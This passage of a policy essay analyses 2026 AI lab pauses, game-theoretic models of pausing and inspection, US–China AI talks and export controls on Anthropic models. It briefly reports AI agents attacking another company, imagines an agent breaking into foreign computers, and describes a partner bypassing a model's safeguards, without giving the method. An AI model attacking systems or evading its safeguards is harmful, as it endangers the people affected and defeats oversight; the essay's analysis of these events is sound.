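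Their proposal could work if the laboratories are in an assurance game and can monitor each other using perplexity or something better. Amodei's proposal could also work in a prisoner's dilemma, because a regulator that can block a release can make racing unprofitable. It would also avoid most of the antitrust problem. But Congress would have to pass it, and Trump's government supports rapid development.

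### Delays that companies chose alone

In both games, a laboratory that expects its rivals to race should race too. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed work in 2026 without an agreement. Axios reports that Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called "a real competitive cost".

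Amodei announced in his November essay that Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that he denied responding to a specific incident. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable.

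OpenAI's pauses are easy to reconcile with the games. A company whose agents have just attacked another company faces lawsuits, regulators and worried customers, so it may well gain more than it loses by delaying. Anthropic's postponement is harder to explain this way, but the company also had self-interested reasons for it. If thieves stole the model, a rival could get years of work for nothing. Amodei also writes that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that other companies copied a practice once they heard it was helping Anthropic recruit. If he is right, restraint brings the company a benefit the table leaves out.

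The delays may also have done Anthropic little harm. It released new models on 9 November and kept selling them. Amodei calls six weeks substantial, because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. But METR, a non-profit that had examined Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A laboratory that stopped completely for six weeks in a year but progressed twice as fast for the rest of it would still make almost 1.8 times as much progress as before.

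A rough calculation with Gan's figures suggests that a six-week delay at one of three laboratories would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 74 per cent, provided the others didn't change course. That reduction would be an enormous benefit to the public if the scenario were accurate, but it would be far too small to make the race safe.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay, but the share price is weak evidence of how they valued it. Anthropic had been listed for only 11 days, and its shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that a large index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. Anthropic had also told investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month.

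### Objections to the proposals

David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, argued in September that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he said, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that protect them from competitors.

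Large companies can afford auditors and evaluators more easily than small ones. But a limit on the speed of the most advanced models would mostly restrict the companies that asked for it and could give smaller rivals time to catch up. Both companies have also done some of what Sacks demanded, though for weeks rather than months.

His point about adversaries is stronger, and Amodei partly accepts it. He wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* replies that slowing American laboratories would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese laboratories would have weaker models to learn from and less to steal. The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese laboratories rely on American work.

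Other critics doubt that the companies are sincere. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American in June that he did not think Anthropic's call to slow down was genuine and that Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or can check when it starts, and that the company decides when its safety work is finished. Its author still believes that Anthropic moved something in its schedule, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

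A selfish motive would not make the proposals bad. DuPont supported limits on CFCs when it expected to profit from the substitutes, and its support made the ozone treaty work better. It matters more whether a company would keep its promise after doing so became expensive, and a six-week delay is too short to show that.

Mowshowitz thinks the proposals are too weak. He supports all of Amodei's principles on assessment, testing and evaluators, but doubts that they would stop anyone. Laboratories already test their models, and an unwilling company could write a risk report that satisfies the law and changes nothing. He thinks Anthropic still has to explain what would happen to a laboratory that failed a test. This objection is stronger against the accord, under which a company that misses a deadline faces only embarrassment.

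### Did any cost-benefit study influence the talks?

There is no public sign that a cost-benefit finding played a part in the accord. Altman and Brockman mention a competitive cost but give no figure and cite no study. Amodei argues against a pause by appealing to the benefits of AI, the danger that authoritarian states will develop powerful AI first, and his belief that laboratories can build AI safely. He quantifies none of these. News reports of the accord do not mention an estimate of what its controls would cost or prevent.

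Amodei made an informal comparison in September, writing that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and might greatly improve safety. His view that the lead over China limits how long any delay can last resembles the 12-month deadline in Gan's work. But nothing suggests that either took the idea from the other, and anyone worried about foreign rivals would probably reach a similar view.

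So far, the laboratories have mostly influenced the economists, rather than the reverse. Fudenberg and Koh's paper is dated 12 days after Amodei's September essay and begins with his proposal. Gan applied his model to the accord after the companies signed it. Managers may have private estimates, but those would probably measure the cost to their own company, which they need to know before deciding whether to delay.

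The existing studies would have helped little with the accord anyway, because they do not estimate the cost of the internal controls and outside audits that the companies agreed to.

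## Governments bargaining over frontier AI

An American law could slow OpenAI and Anthropic but not a lab in China, so Amodei and others also want an international agreement. In 2026 President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, discussed AI at summits where they also negotiated over tariffs and farm goods. Their talks could show whether issue linkage helps or hinders an agreement on AI safety.

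### The September summit

Trump hosted Xi in Washington for three days in late September. They agreed to hold a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ slightly. The White House promised the next exchange "by November", while Beijing promised it "in November". The White House also called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and Beijing called it "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel.

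The AI agreement was one part of an eight-point consensus, according to Mint. The two governments also planned to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and set up a trade council. They extended their trade truce by two months, to 10 January 2027.

That truce dates from October 2025 and covers rare earths, the metals manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, the dispute began when the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and a month later China imposed sweeping controls on rare earths. Both sides then shelved their measures under the truce.

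### What followed in November

Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet. Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and Trump said they would set up "joint guardrails".

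| Subject | Agreed in September | Position after the November summit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI dialogue | Next exchange by or in November | Leaders discussed AI; no separate session announced |
| AI incident channel | To be set up | No public definition of an incident |
| Military AI | – | Spoken understanding that humans stay involved |
| Tariff cuts | $30 billion of goods each way | Trade board met on 13 November; cuts not final |
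| Trade truce | Two more months | Ends on 10 January 2027 |

Neither government appears to have announced a separate November session of the dialogue. If the leaders' meeting counts as the promised exchange, it took place on schedule. Bessent had expected specialists to compare testing methods, but there is no sign that they did. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) says Trump gave no details of the guardrails.

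The understanding on military AI was the most specific result, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appears in no written statement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Monitoring would be hard even with a written text, because inspectors can count missiles but can't easily tell whether an officer thought about a computer's recommendation or just approved it.

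### Did the trade talks help?

Nobody has reported that Washington or Beijing made a concession on trade in exchange for one on AI. The clearest link was between two trade issues, with Beijing making larger purchases of American farm goods conditional on the tariff cuts.

VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel there that the September summit's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. He thought the United States was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up, which complicates cooperation. VOA also quotes Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, who thought the most realistic aim was just to start a conversation about how each country sees the risks.

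Trade probably helped indirectly by giving the two leaders a reason to keep meeting. They met three times between May and November, and could easily add AI to the agenda. George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, thinks starting with easier subjects such as farm trade can build trust.

But the same arrangement makes the AI talks vulnerable to disputes unrelated to safety. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that safety talks had probably become less likely after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. Chinese officials could see the Trump administration fighting over chip policy and did not know whom to talk to. If the truce collapses in January, the AI dialogue could easily collapse too.

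An incident channel is a weak test of linkage because both governments gain from it without either having to compensate the other. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that a likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Neither government wants to mistake such an accident for an attack. But Triolo thought both would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents.

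### Chips as leverage

America's main leverage over China in AI is its control of the best chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the most advanced chip Chinese companies can buy is Nvidia's second-tier H200, for which they need a licence. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on data centres abroad, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

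CNA reports that Trump had already put off tougher limits and quotes him as saying, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there". The talks therefore seem to have restrained American chip policy slightly, but there is no evidence that the United States used chip policy to win any Chinese concession on AI safety.

This leverage may also weaken with time. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were developing their own chips, though he thought they were many years behind. Trump said that if Americans did not sell chips to China, the Chinese would make their own.

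Offering better chips as a side payment for a pause would also make cheating harder to deter. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it gets about four-fifths of its initial progress from the leader's ideas and has less to copy as it draws level. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. The leader would then have much less time to notice cheating, and deterring cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

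If American negotiators offered chips in exchange for a pause, they would therefore make the pause harder to enforce. They could instead sell chips only to countries that accept inspections, much as the Montreal Protocol allowed trade in CFCs only among its members.

### Does restraint hand over the lead?

Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, quotes Trump as saying "whoever wins SI wins". Trump was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". He did not estimate how much value any particular rule would destroy or what it might prevent.

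The argument for this view does not depend on Trump's figures. Gan gives illustrative values for two countries, A and B, that can each pause or advance. Each value combines the chance of surviving, the benefit of controlling advanced AI and the cost of developing it. A's value comes first in each cell.

| | B pauses | B advances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| A advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

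This is the same prisoner's dilemma that the laboratories may face, without a government above the players to fine them.

A safety rule in one country can raise the danger for the world. Gan simulated a cap on the leading country's monthly risk while the follower kept racing. The cap made a catastrophe in the leading country less likely but raised the global risk, because it slowed the leader late in the race, when the follower could catch up by building a very capable model of its own. A study that counted only the leader's risk would have supported the cap.

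In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri rejects the belief that countries must give up safety rules to stay ahead, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it relies on three false promises, the first being that speed brings a lasting lead. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, so a country would permanently give up safety for a short-lived advantage.

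A short lead can also be an argument against restraint, since a country only a few months ahead can lose its place by waiting. Whether that matters depends on whether being first to build some very powerful system would settle the contest, as Trump seems to believe. If it would, even a brief lead at the right moment is very valuable. If rivals can copy that system too, Abiri is right.

He also disputes the promise that deregulation speeds up innovation. Companies told researchers that well-designed rules help them develop products, and investors dislike uncertainty about liability. This is a reasonable defence of testing standards, but not of pacing.

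The third promise is that deregulation improves national security, and his reply to it is more persuasive. A country that races without safeguards gives its enemies tools for propaganda and biological weapons, and may build systems it cannot control. An accident in an American laboratory could harm Americans even if the United States stays ahead of China.

Abiri thinks the belief persists because it suits companies that want to avoid oversight and politicians who want a simple story. That explanation fits 2025, when OpenAI warned the American government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, but it fits less well now that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic are asking for limits.

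Gan's results also suggest that the leader has some room to act alone. In his scenario, the global chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race. It falls to 29 per cent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, and to 27 per cent if both pause. The leader would use up its lead by the end of the pause, but it does research more than seven times as fast as the follower at the same level of capability, so it could move ahead again.

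These low figures assume that the first country to finish can also end the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, even a 24-month joint pause leaves a 79 per cent chance of catastrophe, because the follower later completes its development with weaker safety practices. An agreement to pause for two years might therefore achieve very little if the follower's safety research didn't improve.

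### How long a pause could last

A pause needs inspectors who can catch a country that secretly resumes. In Gan's example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if it complies, 3.2 if it cheats and nobody notices in time, and 1.0 if it cheats and the other country finds out and resumes too. Inspectors need about a 32 per cent chance of catching a country that cheats, because its expected payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5, the same as from complying.

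Inspections must become more frequent as the pause goes on. Both countries keep adding computing power, which Gan assumes doubles every six months, so the later a follower starts cheating, the less time it needs to catch up. Neither country will spend more on inspections than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. The table applies Gan's formula at several dates.

| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | What remains of the gain |
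| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18.9 | 6.9 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China pause AI development from 2035 to 2040. But after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to either country, which is far too soon for a pause of that length.

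Other assumptions give very different dates. Gan calculated the effects of lower or higher monitoring costs and of both countries committing to the same safety research. The last three rows apply his formula to other values.

| Change to the example | Shortest catch-up time at which a pause still works (months) | How long the pause can last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.9 | 18.9 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 | 31.8 months |
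| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 | Cannot start |
| Both do the same verified safety research | – | 25.5 months |
| Control of AI is worth twice as much | 8.9 | Less than 12 months |
| Control of AI is worth eight times as much | 4.9 | More than 24 months |
| Every chance of catastrophe is a tenth as large | 42 | Cannot start |

If control of AI is worth twice as much, cheating becomes more tempting and the pause fails sooner, but at eight times as much the pause lasts longer, because both countries will pay for far more monitoring. Trump's belief that the winner takes everything therefore doesn't by itself rule out an agreement.

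A low estimate of the danger can prevent a deal. Gan assumed a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race and 10 per cent if both pause. If governments think the figures are 4 and 1 per cent, they gain too little from a pause to pay for enough inspectors. Evidence about the size of the risk could therefore decide whether a deal is possible, provided both governments believe it.

Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and control. Even when a pause would work, countries could still race, because each must expect the other to comply. At his minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would still succeed about two-thirds of the time. He also counts only the financial cost of monitoring, not the military or commercial secrets that inspectors could learn.

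Those secrets matter because the most practical verification methods are also the most intrusive. Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal technical methods were not yet feasible, but that physical inspections of data centres could often replace them. Methods that let inspectors confirm what a chip is doing without seeing the rest of a laboratory's work could expose fewer secrets, so research on them may help an agreement as much as diplomacy does.

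### Terms for leaving

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how such an agreement should end. He imagines that China and the members of NATO limit the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and he recommends these terms:

- The agreement lasts five years.
- During that time, a new organisation proposes the conditions for raising the limit.
- If the parties can't agree on the conditions, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end.
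- A country can leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to match the leaders. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke wants members to be able to respond within that time. About 70 per cent of the 86 agreements in one survey have longer notice periods.

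Finke also examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None of them includes a test for whether the treaty has achieved its purpose and can end. Their exit clauses mostly cover countries that want to leave early. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave its missile defence treaty with Russia. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003, but many other members still don't recognise that withdrawal.

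An exit clause weakens an agreement but makes governments more willing to sign it. The Concorde treaty had no such clause, which made it hard for Britain to withdraw. A government whose view of AI may change within a year has more reason than most to want one. Finke also argues that a country with no legal way out is more likely to break the agreement.

His proposal gives an advantage to any government that wants development to resume. The limit expires after five years unless the parties agree otherwise, so such a government only has to reject every proposed condition and refuse an extension. If the limit instead stayed in force until the parties agreed to change it, cautious governments would have the advantage, but fewer countries would probably join.

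Laboratories that expected the limit to end could also prepare by stockpiling chips. If computing power grows as Gan assumes, it would increase about a thousandfold in five years. A five-year agreement would probably have to limit chips as well as how laboratories use them.

### The restriction on Anthropic's models

The American government did not need a treaty to restrict a domestic company, but it still ended up negotiating. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic disabled its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after the Commerce Department imposed export controls on them. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that the order required the company to suspend all use by foreign nationals, including those it employed.

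Fable was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. The government said that a trusted partner, which Gold identifies as Amazon, had found a way to bypass these safeguards and give Fable the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the methods were simple and that other publicly available models had similar weaknesses. If those models were equally capable, the ban removed little danger, because an attacker could switch to one of them, but the discovery mattered more if they were weaker.

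Anthropic and the government talked regularly after the ban. In late June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* describes the terms, which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, set out in a letter. Anthropic promised to look harder for security risks, to work with the government on security for future models, and to report malicious use. The department kept the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

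Some technical analysis supported each step. The ban followed Amazon's report, and *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department lifted it after reviewing national security concerns. A source told The AZB that Anthropic had added a safeguard and fixed the weaknesses regulators found. But *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department never explained the controls, so outsiders can't judge the review.

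Neither side appears to have published a cost-benefit analysis. The order applied to one company rather than setting a general rule, so it probably did not need the White House review that new regulations go through. Officials who feared an imminent attack may also have had no time for a full study. They could still have made a rough break-even estimate and checked whether attackers could get the same abilities from other models.

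There seems to have been no cost-benefit finding for the bargaining to override. The bargaining may still have produced a sensible result, since the company improved its safeguards and customers began to get the models back after 19 days. The department could also punish a broken promise by restoring the controls, a power that the White House accord did not give anyone.

The government used a softer version of the same approach with OpenAI. In June the White House asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI said it did not believe this kind of process should become "the long-term default".

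### Who supports a wider pact

Most advocates of an international agreement to limit AI are outside government. Finke cites several proposals from researchers, and polls that suggest public support in the United States and Britain, though there is little polling data for most other countries. He also says that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, speaking at the World Economic Forum in 2026, favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

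In November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Democrats had just won control of both chambers, but a treaty would still need a two-thirds majority in the Senate and a president willing to negotiate it. In Shenzhen Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules.

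Xi said China and the United States should keep AI under human control, which commits China to no particular limit. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chan thought Trump was willing to talk because Trump felt confident of America's lead. If so, Trump might become less willing as China catches up, which is when both countries would have most to gain from slowing down together.

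Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with the tariff cuts unfinished and less than a month of the truce left. Their officials also have to decide what counts as an AI incident.
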